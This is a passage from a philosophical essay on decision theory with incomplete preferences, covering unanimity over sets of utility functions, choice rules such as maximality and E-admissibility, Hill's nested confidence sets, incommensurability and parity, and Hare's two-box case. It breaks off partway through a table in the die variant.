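One can still force such an agent to choose between the ticket and a draw from an urn, but in the middle of the range its choice need not reflect a probability it already held.

### Conjectures and criticism

Critical rationalism gives a more general reason not to use weights. Karl Popper developed it from his account of science, in which scientists propose bold hypotheses and try to refute them. Critical rationalists hold that argument and experience can show a claim to be wrong but can never support it, even partially. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007), the philosopher David Miller extends this to policies. He argues that nobody needs a reason to adopt a proposition or policy, and that the only thing contrary to reason is keeping one that has failed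 serious criticism.

On this view, each completion in a conjecture set is a guess that needs no backing, and the agent keeps it until she finds something wrong with it. Suppose that one philosophy-first conjecture has a utility function on which no salary could make up for giving up philosophy. If the agent considers a legal job at ten million dollars a year and realises that she would take it, she discards the conjecture. She doesn't need to know how probable it was, and discarding it doesn't make the remaining conjectures more probable.

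In *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007), Miller applies the same idea to action. People use theories to eliminate courses of action, he says, not to generate them. If what an agent knows rules out every course but one, it should take that one. Usually it knows much less, and he distinguishes three situations:

- No proposal has survived criticism. The agent has to invent new ones and proceed by trial and error.
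- One proposal has survived serious tests and the others have never faced any. His example is a headache, with aspirin as the tested remedy and mackerel and marmalade macaroons as the untested one.
- Several proposals sometimes work, and the agent knows how often. Aspirin clears 99% of headaches, say, and macaroons 2%.

In the second situation Miller denies that past success justifies taking the aspirin or that the macaroons' lack of a record counts against them. He thinks the agent should criticise both remedies as severely as it can, and he suspects that biochemistry would then rule out the macaroons. He also thinks practical mistakes are harder to undo than theoretical ones, so he favours proposals whose unwanted effects people can reverse. For the undecided lawyer-philosopher, that would favour a summer in a law office over a three-year degree. *The Credence Assumption* adds that choosing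 from a fixed list by a formula leaves out the most important part of a decision, which is thinking of new options. That is good advice, but it doesn't help the lawyer-philosopher once she has run out of ideas.

The third situation is hard for this philosophy. Almost everyone would take the aspirin, and the obvious reason is that it works more often. Miller can't use that reason, because a frequency of 99% does not imply that *this* headache will respond. He suggests instead that a prudent agent treats the more frequent outcome as certain because insurance against the rarer one is cheaper. But he admits grave doubts about this explanation and asks his audience what is wrong with it. He also concedes that critical rationalism lacks a well-developed account of practical decisions. *David Miller and Rationality without "Good Reasons"?* rejects as too radical his attempt to do without good reasons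 for action.

The economist Max Albert takes a more moderate position in *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory*. He doubts that following Bayesian theory is in a decision maker's own interest, but he thinks that someone who believes in propensities, meaning objective tendencies of a set-up to produce an outcome, would accept expected utility for risks of that kind, at least in simple problems. This allows the aspirin, but it doesn't support putting weights on completions, because no set-up produces "ranks law first" in a stable share of cases. So one can refuse weights without also refusing to learn from frequencies, which is what makes Miller's version so hard to accept.

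Eliminating options gives the agent a rule of choice without probabilities. If every remaining conjecture about the agent's preferences ranks the same available alternative above an option, the agent can discard that option, because none of the conjectures gives a reason to keep it.

### Unanimity over a set of utility functions

The corresponding rule for preferences is unanimity, under which the agent prefers one option to another only if every candidate completion ranks the first option higher. Economists have worked out which incomplete preferences over gambles can be represented this way.

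In 1962 Aumann dropped completeness from the usual axioms of expected utility theory. He proved that, for gambles over finitely many outcomes and under a mild continuity condition, there is a utility function u that gives gamble p a higher expected utility than gamble q whenever the agent prefers p to q. The converse fails, because u also ranks pairs that the agent does not. The result guarantees at least one completion that obeys expected utility theory, much as Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees at least one completion of a partial order.

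Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok obtained a result in both directions in 2004, using a *set* of utility functions. Their theorem concerns weak preference over gambles on a compact set of outcomes, such as any finite set. The preference must be reflexive and transitive, and must meet two further conditions:

- Independence: mixing both p and q with a third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes how they compare.
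- Continuity: if p is weakly preferred to q at every stage of a converging sequence, it is weakly preferred at the limit.

These conditions hold exactly when there is a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Different sets can represent the same preferences. Multiplying a member by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the preferences. Neither does adding a weighted sum of existing members to the set, since anything the members all agree on also holds for their sum. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when applying these operations and taking limits expands both into the same collection.

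Unanimity therefore does not require a common scale. Tripling u₂ can change which of two options has the higher weighted sum, but it cannot change whether u₁ and u₂ rank them the same way. A Bayesian who knew neither the weights nor the scale, and accepted only conclusions that held for every possible choice of both, would arrive at the same preferences as unanimity gives.

Truman Bewley's model, which he circulated in 1986, also uses unanimity, but applies it to probability distributions over states of the world. His agent has a single utility function and a set of these distributions, and it prefers one act to another only if the first has a higher expected utility on every distribution. It may be unable to decide whether to insure its house because it does not know how likely a flood is, even though it knows exactly how much it would mind one. The distributions are candidate descriptions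 of the facts, not completions of the agent's tastes.

An agent can be unsure of both probabilities and utilities. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) classifies the possible representations and explains that sets of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function, are awkward because averaging two pairs need not produce another pair. Take a prize of middling value, between a worst prize worth 0 and a best prize worth 1. In the first pair, rain has probability 0.9 and the middling prize is worth 0.8. In the second, rain has probability 0.1 and the middling prize is worth 0.2. If we average the expected utilities state by state, rain gets probability 0.5, but the prize is now worth 0.74 in the rain and 0.26 in dry weather, which no single utility function can represent.

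In 1995, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane gave axioms for sets of pairs and found that such a set need not be convex or even connected. They used transfinite induction because the usual geometric proofs fail for such sets. Nau gets a simpler result for finitely many states and prizes by first letting utilities depend on the state. Without completeness, the remaining axioms give a closed convex set of state-dependent functions. Adding the standard axiom that preferences between prizes don't depend on the state guarantees only that at least one member of the set is an ordinary pair. A representation entirely by pairs needs a stronger version of that axiom.

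### Choosing from a set of candidates

Unanimity leaves many pairs of options unranked, and an agent often has to choose between them anyway. There are several rules for making such choices, and they can select different options even with two candidates and three options. Let x be a career in law, y a career in philosophy and z a job teaching legal ethics, which is tolerable on either candidate.

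| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Maximal? | E-admissible? | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | yes | yes | 0 | 10 |
| y | 0 | 10 | yes | yes | 0 | 10 |
| z | 4 | 4 | yes | no | 4 | 6 |

*Maximality* permits an option unless another available option beats it on every candidate. It permits all three here, since each option beats each of the others on one of the two candidates. *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced, permits an option only if it is best on at least one candidate, so it excludes z. *Maximin* picks the option whose lowest value on any candidate is highest, which is z. *Minimax regret* measures how far each option falls short of the best available option on each candidate, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is also z, which falls short by 6 on both candidates, whereas x falls short by 0 on u₁ and by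 10 on u₂.

No weighting agrees with those two rules. With weight w on u₁, x scores 10w, y scores 10(1 − w) and z scores 4. At least one of x and y always scores 5 or more, so z never has the highest score.

Even a cautious agent does better to toss a coin between x and y than to choose z. The coin has an expected utility of 5 on both candidates, against 4 for z, so the agent prefers the coin to z by unanimity. If the coin is available, z is no longer maximal, and the coin ranks above it under both maximin and minimax regret. An agent that still wants z must reject expected utility within each candidate or doubt that it would abide by the toss. That doubt is serious, because once the coin has landed on x, the agent again has x, y and z to choose from, and z is again the maximin choice.

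The coin also helps explain why maximality and E-admissibility disagree about z. If the agent knows nothing about how x, y and z compare, then z ≻ x ≻ y is a possible completion, which puts z first. For a finite menu, any maximal option in a known order comes first, or ties for first, on some completion, so the two rules agree whenever the set contains every completion. They disagree here because the set contains only u₁ and u₂. But once the agent knows that it prefers the coin to z, no candidate that obeys expected utility theory can put z first, because such a candidate would have to value z at least as much as the average of x and y, and preferring the coin means valuing z less than that average.

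Minimax regret and maximin also bring back the problem of scale, because both compare numbers across candidates. If we triple u₂, the largest regrets become 30 for x, 10 for y and 18 for z, and minimax regret now picks y. If we instead add 10 to u₂, maximin picks x, whose worst value is then 10. Neither change alters the preferences that u₂ represents. Regret also depends on options that the agent rejects. If we add an option v with values 16 and −5 to the original menu, the largest regrets become 10 for x, 16 for y, 12 for z and 15 for v, so the agent switches from z to x.

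Maximality and E-admissibility avoid these problems because they compare options only within a candidate. Either rule may leave the agent with several permissible options and no advice on which to take. Even so, these rules seem the more consistent choice for an agent who refused weights because there was no common scale.

### What larger menus add

Adding a weighted sum of members to a set never changes the unanimous preferences, so an observer who knows only how an agent compares pairs cannot recover the agent's set. Choices from larger menus can sometimes distinguish sets that produce the same pairwise comparisons. For example, if z in the table is worth 6 instead of 4 on both candidates, then on the average of u₁ and u₂, x and y are worth 5 and z is worth 6. One agent has the set {u₁, u₂}, and a second agent's set also includes this average. Under E-admissibility, both agents may choose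 either option from any pair. When all three options are available, the first agent may choose only x or y, while the second may also choose z.

The two sets differ on whether z can beat x and y *at the same time*. It beats only y on u₁ and only x on u₂, but it beats both on the average. Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, describes this as information about how comparisons depend on one another, such as "*a* is preferred to *b* if *a* is preferred to *c*". Hill restores uniqueness by considering only *full* sets, which in effect discards this information. A full set contains every complete ranking, ties allowed, that agrees with what the set's members have in common.

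Maximality also discards it, because the rule depends only on pairwise comparisons. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2010 that E-admissibility keeps it when only the probabilities vary. In that case, E-admissible choices from menus of every size distinguish any two sets of probabilities, whatever their shape.

### One relation for argument and another for action

An agent that uses one of these rules to choose z over x acts as if it preferred z, but it need not believe that z is better. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) propose using two preference relations to mark this difference.

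The first relation, ≽\*, contains the preferences that a decision maker could convince any reasonable person to accept, given her goals. It is usually incomplete. The second, ≽^, contains the choices that nobody could convince her are wrong. It is complete because she eventually has to act. They compare the two relations to criminal and civil law. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt and otherwise acquits, whereas a civil court has no such default and must decide for one side, even on weaker grounds.

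In their model she has one utility function and a single set of probability distributions, which generates both relations. She has f ≽\* g if the expected utility of f is at least as high as that of g under every distribution, as in Bewley's model, and f ≽^ g if the lowest expected utility of f is at least as high as the lowest expected utility of g. Two conditions connect the relations. Whatever holds in the first must hold in the second, and if the first does not rank an uncertain act at least as high as a sure outcome, the second must rank the sure outcome at least as high as the act. For example, suppose a bet pays 10 units if some event occurs and nothing otherwise, and the probability of the event is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the bet is worth between 3 and 7. The first relation does not rank the bet against a sure 4, but under the second she takes the 4.

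The distinction also applies to candidate completions, but their rule for the second relation is harder to apply. Ranking options by lowest expected utility makes sense in their model because it uses one utility function throughout. With several utility functions, this becomes the maximin rule of the last example, whose choice changed when we added a constant to u₂. An agent could instead choose one completion from its set and act on it. It would then have a complete and transitive ranking that extends its well-founded preferences, and would admit that it could have chosen another completion.

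Another possible rule calls f acceptable against g whenever *some* candidate ranks f at least as high as g. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita 2025) contrasts this rule with Bewley's, again for probability distributions. Bewley's "for all" rule is transitive but incomplete, while the "for some" rule is complete but intransitive. The two careers show how transitivity fails. A is at least as good as B on a law-first completion, and B is at least as good as A+ on a philosophy-first completion, but A is not at least as good as A+ on any completion.

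Nakamura and Yanagita also study mixtures of the two rules, in which an agent has several sets of distributions. Under one test, f is at least as good as g if it does at least as well on *every* distribution in *some* set. Under the other, it must do at least as well on *some* distribution in *every* set. They show that requiring completeness amounts to accepting a preference when either test supports it. Requiring a weak form of transitivity, which only forbids reversals between sure outcomes, amounts to accepting a preference only when both tests support it. To satisfy both requirements, the agent can average the advantages that the two tests assign to f, which does not involve putting a probability on any distribution.

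### Games between players with incomplete preferences

In Harsanyi's games, players who don't know each other's preferences assign probabilities to each other's types. Sophie Bade's *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Preferences* (2005) defines equilibrium without such probabilities. In her games, a combination of actions is an equilibrium if no player can reach an outcome she strictly prefers by changing only her own action. A player may therefore keep her action because the alternative is worse, equally good or unranked.

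Bade assumes that each player's preferences are reflexive and transitive. A strategy profile is then an equilibrium of the game if and only if it is an equilibrium of at least one game that results from completing every player's preferences. The completions must keep known ties as well as strict preferences. If a player cannot switch to a strictly better outcome under some completion, she cannot do so under her original preferences either, because the completion keeps all her strict preferences. Conversely, for any equilibrium of the original game, each player's preferences have a completion that ranks the equilibrium outcome at least as high as every outcome she could reach by switching, so the profile is still an equilibrium under these completions.

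Suppose that Ann and Ben each choose between a concert and a film. Ben wants only to meet Ann. Ann prefers each event with Ben to the same event alone, but has no other preferences. Her four outcomes have the same known order as the careers, with A+ as the concert with Ben, A as the concert alone, B+ as the film with Ben and B as the film alone. If they meet at either event, Ann could switch only to the other event alone, which she does not prefer, so both meetings are equilibria. There are no other equilibria, because Ben will switch if they miss each other.

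| Ann's completions without ties | Ann's best action | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B | always the concert | meeting at the concert |
| The four with A+ ≻ B and B+ ≻ A | go where Ben goes | both meetings |
| B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A | always the film | meeting at the film |

The equilibria of all the completions, taken together, are the same two meetings, and completions with ties add no others. The theorem requires all the completions because a smaller conjecture set can lose equilibria, for the same reason that E-admissibility excluded z.

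Bade also shows when weighted sums are enough to find the equilibria. Suppose that each player chooses from a convex set of actions and that several utility functions, each concave in her own action, represent her preferences. For example, a firm choosing its output might care about both profits and sales. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium is also an equilibrium of a game in which each player maximizes some weighted sum of her utility functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Conversely, any equilibrium for strictly positive weights is an equilibrium of the original game. The weights are a device for searching through the possibilities and do not represent any player's beliefs.

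Doing without probabilities makes the prediction vaguer. If Ben had a probability for each of Ann's completions, he could estimate where she is likely to go. Bade's theorem leaves him with two possible meetings and no way to choose between them.

### Far-fetched candidates and degrees of confidence

Requiring unanimity means that any single candidate can block a preference. If nine hundred conjectures rank law above philosophy and one bizarre conjecture does the reverse, the agent has no preference between law and philosophy. The agent can remove the bizarre conjecture, but then needs a reason for putting the cutoff there. Critics can object that the choice of members is arbitrary and that the agent's preferences depend on it. They can also repeat the argument from evidence, since two people with strong evidence for opposite rankings may hold the same set.

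Hill responds in *Confidence in preferences* by replacing the single set with a series of nested sets. The smallest contains the completions that the agent finds most plausible, and each larger set adds less plausible ones. The larger the set in which every completion includes a preference, the more confident the agent is in that preference. Hill illustrates this with moral dilemmas. A person may be confident that she would sacrifice one life to save a thousand, less confident about one life to save ten, and quite unsure whether to sacrifice a gifted musician for a talented economist.

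The importance of a decision determines which set applies. The agent consults only the smallest set for a trivial choice and a large set for a grave one. Hill uses the term "cautiousness coefficient" for the function that assigns a set to each level of importance. The agent may choose an option if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu according to *every* completion in the relevant set. This rule is much stricter than maximality or E-admissibility. Often no option satisfies it, and the agent then defers the decision. A judge does something similar when he finds a case very difficult and declares it fit for appeal.

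Suppose the smallest set contains only the agent's most plausible completion, A+ ≻ A ≻ B+ ≻ B. The next set adds A+ ≻ B+ ≻ A ≻ B, and the largest also includes the far-fetched B+ ≻ B ≻ A+ ≻ A.

| Importance | Completions consulted | Choice from A and B+ | Choice from A and B | Choice from A+ and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | first | A | A | A+ |
| Medium | first two | defer | A | A+ |
| High | all three | defer | defer | A+ |

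The far-fetched completion now blocks a choice only when the stakes are very high, which is when an agent might well want to consider it. If the agent cannot defer, Hill recommends an option in which it has the most confidence. When the options are A and B, that is A at every level of importance.

Hill also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for choices to fit the model. At each fixed level of importance, an option permissible in a large menu must be permissible in any smaller menu that contains it. If x is permissible in one menu and y in another, and y is also available in the first, then x must be permissible when the menus are combined. An option permissible when a decision matters a lot must remain permissible when the decision matters less. These conditions determine a unique coarsest order of plausibility and a unique cautiousness coefficient, provided the nested sets are full.

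A later model applies the same idea to beliefs. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) describes an urn of black and white balls from which someone has seen 15 draws, nine of them black. She can take a small bet on black that is worth taking if the proportion of black balls is above 0.4. If the proportion were exactly 0.4, nine or more black draws out of 15 would occur about 9.5% of the time, so a test at the 10% level rejects 0.4 and a test at the 5% level doesn't. She may reasonably accept the small bet yet have no preference about the same bet with stakes 100,000 times as large. Bewley's model rules out this combination, because changing only the size of the stakes cannot affect whether the distributions agree.

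The drawback of this view is that it allows only a weaker form of transitivity. An agent may be willing to raise its bet by one small unit at every step and still have no preference between the enormous final bet and no bet at all. If it must choose in such cases, it can either rely only on beliefs in which it has enough confidence for the stakes, as a government does when it bases climate policy on scientific certainties alone, or follow its hunches, like an entrepreneur.

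Nested sets largely answer the argument from evidence. The two people with opposite evidence can now hold the same completions in opposite orders, one with a law-first completion in the smallest set and the other with a philosophy-first one. Some arbitrariness remains, though it is less harmful. The agent still needs grounds for her order of plausibility, and someone 60% sure that she ranks law first would order two candidates just as someone 95% sure would. The person who is 95% sure could consult the philosophy-first candidate only for more important decisions, but Hill treats that threshold as reflecting her taste for caution, not her evidence.

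An order of plausibility also differs from a set of weights, and Hill points out that neither kind of structure contains the other. Weights add up, so a hundred implausible completions with a weight of 0.006 each outweigh a single plausible one with a weight of 0.4. In the nested model they never outweigh it, and for an unimportant choice the agent ignores all hundred. An agent who assigns weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two incompatible claims gives some credence to each, whereas an agent in Hill's model can have confidence in at most one of them. Hill's agent also needs no common utility scale, because it never adds utilities across completions.

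The nested sets do bring back the idea that some candidates deserve more attention than others before any of them has been refuted. Cailloux and Destercke's adviser, who knows only that a client's ranking meets certain conditions, could easily accept that. A strict follower of Miller could not, because calling one surviving conjecture more plausible than another grants it the partial support that Miller says no argument can give. The follower could keep the nested sets only by treating their order as a record of how severely the agent has tested each conjecture so far. He would then have to explain, as in the aspirin example, why an agent should rely on that record when the stakes are low.

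## The view that some options cannot be ranked, and a test with two closed boxes

A conjecture set and a probability distribution both treat a completion as a ranking that the agent might turn out to have or might come to adopt. Whether this makes sense depends on which of Amartya Sen's two kinds of incompleteness the agent has. Incompleteness is *tentative* when the agent has not yet ranked two options but might do so after more thought or with more information. It is *assertive* when the agent holds that the two options have no ranking. Of two agents with the same known order, the one with tentative incompleteness says that she does not know how law compares with philosophy, while the one with assertive incompleteness claims to know that neither career is better and that they are not equally good.

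The second agent considers every completion false, because each one makes A better than B, worse than B or equally good, and she denies all three. A follower of Miller who shared her view would have to discard the whole conjecture set. She could still use completions as a mathematical device, like the weights in Bade's theorem, but she has no reason to give any of them a probability or to wait for evidence in its favour.

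### Gaps that more information would not close

The best evidence for assertive incompleteness comes from cases where the agent already knows everything that seems relevant. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who can save either her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche. She is close to both and has no preference about which one lives. She then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims. If her mother died, she would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't help her choose. She has known both parents all her life, and it is hard to say what further fact about them could settle her choice.

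In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against incomparability but describe its appeal fairly. In their example, neither an artist's life nor a banker's seems better for Patricia, even when both are specified in full detail.

Regan would answer that she still does not know her own ranking. But something has to make it true that she has one. The obvious candidates are her feelings, her considered judgements and her dispositions to choose, and in these cases all three may fail to rank the options. If forced to choose, she would, but she might choose differently the next day and regard neither choice as a mistake. A ranking that showed in none of her feelings, judgements or dispositions would be hard to distinguish from no ranking.

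Joseph Raz gives a different reason in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that part of having some things, such as friendships, is refusing to put a price on them. Someone who would exchange a friend's company for a large enough sum does not understand friendship as a friend does. If a person who refuses to compare friendship with money began to do so, she would be changing her relationship to her friends, not discovering a preference she already had. The argument applies only to goods of this kind. It does not cover a choice between law and philosophy, for example, because being a good lawyer does not require refusing to compare the two.

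Another argument is mathematical and concerns infinite populations. Suppose two outcomes give infinitely many people welfare levels of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Tarsney and colleagues cite theorems by William Zame and Luc Lauwers showing that, under fairly weak assumptions, no complete ranking of such outcomes has a finite description. Completions exist only in the sense that the axiom of choice guarantees them, and no finite agent could represent one, let alone find out that it was correct. This is the clearest case of completions that are purely a mathematical device, though also the furthest from ordinary choices.

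Bales and colleagues add that a finite mind can't compare infinitely many possible outcomes, so completeness is an impossible requirement. This argument supports incompleteness but doesn't show that it is ever assertive, because the agent might be able to rank any particular pair if she thought about it.

### Incommensurability and parity

Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) reports that his "mark of incommensurability" is insensitivity to small improvements, as in the example of the legal and philosophical careers. Ruth Chang agrees that neither option in such a pair is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She holds that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls *parity*.

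Chang's main argument uses a chain of comparisons. Mozart was clearly a more creative artist than a very bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang claims that such a small improvement can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones. If that is right, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. But neither seems better, and by the test of small improvements they aren't equal either.

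The weak step is the claim about small improvements. It resembles the argument that one more grain of sugar never makes a difference to a cup of coffee, and a critic can say that comparability fades somewhere along the chain without failing at any identifiable step. This dispute matters little for the use of completions. Parity is not transitive, since A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, while A+ is better than A. A completion has no place for a fourth relation, so it misdescribes pairs that are on a par just as it misdescribes incomparable ones.

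### The proposal that the comparison is vague

John Broome proposed in 1997 that these comparisons are vague. Imagine a series of legal careers that differ only in salary, rising a dollar at a time from almost nothing to several million a year, and compare each with a fixed career in philosophy. Philosophy is better for the person in question at the lowest salaries, and law is better at the highest. Neither claim seems true in between. Raz holds that both claims are false there, while Broome holds that they are neither true nor false, like the claim that a borderline-bald man is bald.

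Broome argues from the edges of the zone. It is hard to believe that law becomes better at exactly one dollar figure, so the upper edge must be vague. Suppose that the two options are truly incommensurable within the zone. At a salary on its vague upper edge, it is false that philosophy is better but not false that law is better. Broome says that this advantage is enough to make law better. If we had to give a prize to the better of the two, it would be wrong to give it to philosophy. But if law is better at that salary, the salary was not on the vague edge. So a zone of incommensurability could not have vague edges, and Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague.

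Erik Carlson and others reject what Broome calls the collapsing principle, the step from "not false that law is better" to "law is better". They have a point, since a borderline claim should not become true just because the rival claim is false, and someone who believes in incommensurability has no independent reason to accept the principle.

If Broome is right, however, the many ways of making "better" precise closely resemble a conjecture set. Each way, usually called a *sharpening*, ranks every option and keeps the comparisons that are clearly true. On the standard theory, a vague statement is true if it holds on every sharpening, which is the same as the unanimity rule. A set of sharpenings can also record links between comparisons, such as that raising both salaries equally never changes which career is better.

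But a conjecture can be right, so an agent with a conjecture set can investigate its members and reject those that fail. No sharpening is right, so an agent facing vagueness has nothing to investigate and can only decide to use the word more precisely. Weights also lose their meaning, because neither a bet on "law is better" nor a bet on "law is not better" would ever pay out. Broome's view still keeps completeness, because the sentence "either law is better, or philosophy is, or they are equally good" holds on every sharpening and is therefore true, though none of its three parts is. Raz and Chang both deny the whole sentence.

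Chang objects that vagueness cannot explain why hard choices are hard. If a form asks a borderline bald man whether he is bald, he can tick either box and nothing remains to settle. Someone who chose a career in law by stipulating that law counts as "better" would still feel she had not settled the question. This objection has some force, but the feeling may come from how much is at stake. If a pension depended on being bald, few people would be content to tick a box at random.

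### Hare's two closed boxes

The dispute so far has been about how to describe a gap in preferences. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) devised a case where the answer affects what the agent should do. The agent has no preference between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one does not create a preference. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which item goes in which of two closed boxes. They toss it again to decide which box gets a dollar, and the agent sees the dollar go into the left one. She may take one box.

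| | A is in the left box | B is in the left box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | A+ | B+ |
| Take the right box | B | A |

On any completion with utility function u, the left box has an expected utility of ½u(A+) + ½u(B+), and the right box has ½u(A) + ½u(B). The left box's expected utility is always higher because u(A+) > u(A) and u(B+) > u(B). Suppose the items are the two careers and the $1,000 raise replaces the dollar. With the earlier utilities, where the choice of career matters ten times as much as the raise, the left box has an expected utility of 6 and the right box 5, whether the agent ranks law or philosophy first.

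Yet in both columns of the table she has no preference between what the boxes contain. If A is in the left box, she is choosing between A+ and B, which she does not rank. Otherwise she is choosing between B+ and A, which she does not rank either.

Hare considers two theories. *Prospectism* permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of the agent's preferences. This is E-admissibility when the set contains every coherent completion, and it requires the agent to take the left box. *Deferentialism* lets the agent defer to the preferences she would have if she could see inside the boxes. Since she would then have no preference, it permits her to take either box. According to Bales and colleagues, Hare finds both theories appealing and leans towards prospectism.

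### Arguments for taking the dollar

Hare's first argument is that the agent knows of a reason to take the left box, the added dollar, and knows of no reason to take the right one. His second argument uses a simpler case, in which a coin decides whether a single box holds A or B, and the agent may take the box with or without a dollar. She should obviously take the dollar. In both cases, taking the dollar gives her an even chance of A+ or B+, and leaving it gives her an even chance of A or B. So if only outcomes and their probabilities matter, she must also take the left box in the two-box case.

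The principle behind this is *stochastic dominance*. Roughly, one gamble is better than another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. Most theories of choice under risk satisfy this principle, including those that allow people to be very cautious. A critic of prospectism can still say that using it begs the question when some outcomes cannot be ranked.

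Francis and Gustafsson offer an argument that does not assume the full principle. Let A be eating an apple, B eating an orange and C eating poison. The agent cannot rank A and B, but both are better than C in every respect. If a coin toss decides whether she gets the apple or the poison, she should surely not care which of them heads gives her, and the same goes for the orange and the poison. The argument then uses four gambles on three equally likely states.

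| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | apple | orange | poison |
| G₂ | poison | orange | apple |
| G₃ | orange | poison | apple |
| G₄ | orange | apple | poison |

G₁ and G₂ agree in state 2 and otherwise only swap apple and poison, so she should be indifferent between them. The same holds for G₂ and G₃, which agree in state 3 and swap orange and poison, and for G₃ and G₄, which agree in state 1 and swap apple and poison. By transitivity, she is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. These agree in state 3, so she must be indifferent about which of the first two states gives her the apple and which the orange.

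Suppose someone changes the right box so that it always holds the same item as the left box, but without the dollar. The left box is better than this altered box whichever way the coin landed. The agent is indifferent between the altered box and the real right box, because they differ only in which coin result puts which item in the box. So she should prefer the left box to the right.

The argument relies on transitivity and on the *sure-thing principle*, under which an agent comparing two gambles should ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. A defender of the right box could reject that principle, but she would have to explain why such a plausible-sounding rule fails in this case, where nobody is being cautious about risk. Her other option, which is worse, is to care which side of a fair coin brings the poison.

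### Arguments for allowing either box

The case for the right box starts from the agent's certainty that she would not prefer the contents of the left box if she saw them. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, turns this into a constraint on any theory of choice. Roughly, rationality can't require someone to choose an option she is certain is no better than another. Schoenfield points out that every theory philosophers had defended for agents with sets of utility functions violates this constraint.

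Bales and colleagues defend a closely related principle, *Competitiveness*. An action is competitive if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The principle is that competitive actions are always permissible. Taking either box is competitive. In the one-box case, only taking the dollar is competitive, which explains, without appeal to completions, why that choice seems obvious.

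They also attack Hare's first argument with an example about a charity. A person who has lost everything in a fire may take one of two boxes. A coin decides which box holds a voucher for suits (A) and which holds a voucher for casual clothes (B). One box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the charity puts the casual voucher in the box without the dollar and adds a suit to both boxes. Having a suit together with casual clothes is far better for her than anything else on offer. If she counts the chance of each voucher, the chance of the added suit, and the dollar as separate reasons, the two boxes differ only in the dollar. But she should take the box without the dollar, because it gives her an even chance of getting both a suit and casual clothes.

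The example shows that one can't always add up reasons item by item. It does not count against prospectism, because utilities attach to whole outcomes and so can reflect the value of the combination. The problem also doesn't arise in Hare's case, where the dollar is worth having with either item.

Ryan Doody objects that prospectism can require an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Take three equally likely states, and let A++ be A with two dollars added. The first gamble gives A+, B and A in the three states, and the second gives A, A++ and B+. The first gamble does better in the first state, and the outcomes in the other two states are unranked, so the first gamble is never worse and may be better. Doody's Principle of Predominance therefore permits the agent to choose it. But prospectism requires the second, which has the higher expected utility on every completion because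 it offers the same three outcomes with two of them improved. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody also argues that no theory for agents with incomplete preferences can jointly satisfy a handful of individually plausible constraints.

This is an uncomfortable result for anyone who uses completions, but the reasoning behind it has a worse result of its own. Francis and Gustafsson consider the stronger rule that an agent must *prefer* any gamble that is never worse and sometimes better:

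| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A+ | B | A |
| Second gamble | A | A+ | B |
| Third gamble | B | A | A+ |

The three states are equally likely. The first gamble has a better outcome than the second in state 1, the second has a better outcome than the third in state 2, and the third has a better outcome than the first in state 3. All other comparisons between outcomes in the same state are unranked. The rule therefore produces a circle of preferences among three gambles that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Doody accepts only the permission, which avoids the circle, but Francis and Gustafsson think that his reasons for the permission support the preference just as well.

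They also deny that people may always defer to their better-informed selves. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if a coin lands heads and another pays a dollar if it lands tails. An uninformed agent should be indifferent between them, although an informed one certainly would not be. Or suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows that an informed version of herself would never decline to bet, yet declining may be the only sensible choice. Deference is clearly right when she knows *which* option her informed self would prefer. A defender of the right box needs a further reason to extend deference to cases where the informed self has no preference.

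A rescue case makes deferentialism even harder to defend. A review of Hare's *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes someone who has no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half. Under deferentialism, she may still have no preference when she has no idea which person is in which place. But in that case, going to the one she can reach sooner seems clearly right. On balance, the arguments favour taking the dollar.

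### A die in place of the coin

A Bayesian also takes the left box. On each completion, the left box's advantage is half the value of the raise to A plus half the value of the raise to B, and both are positive. Any weighted sum of these advantages is therefore positive, whatever the weights and whatever unit each utility function uses. Maximality, E-admissibility, maximin and minimax regret also select the left box, without using weights. Hare's case therefore tests whether completions should guide choice at all, but provides no evidence about whether they need probabilities.

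Bales and colleagues consider a variant that does separate weighted from unweighted completions, though they use it for another purpose. A die replaces the first coin. If it lands on six, A goes in the box with the money and B in the other, and otherwise the items go the other way round. With the careers and utilities used above, the expected values are these:

| | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
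| Law-first completion | 2.7 | 8.3 |
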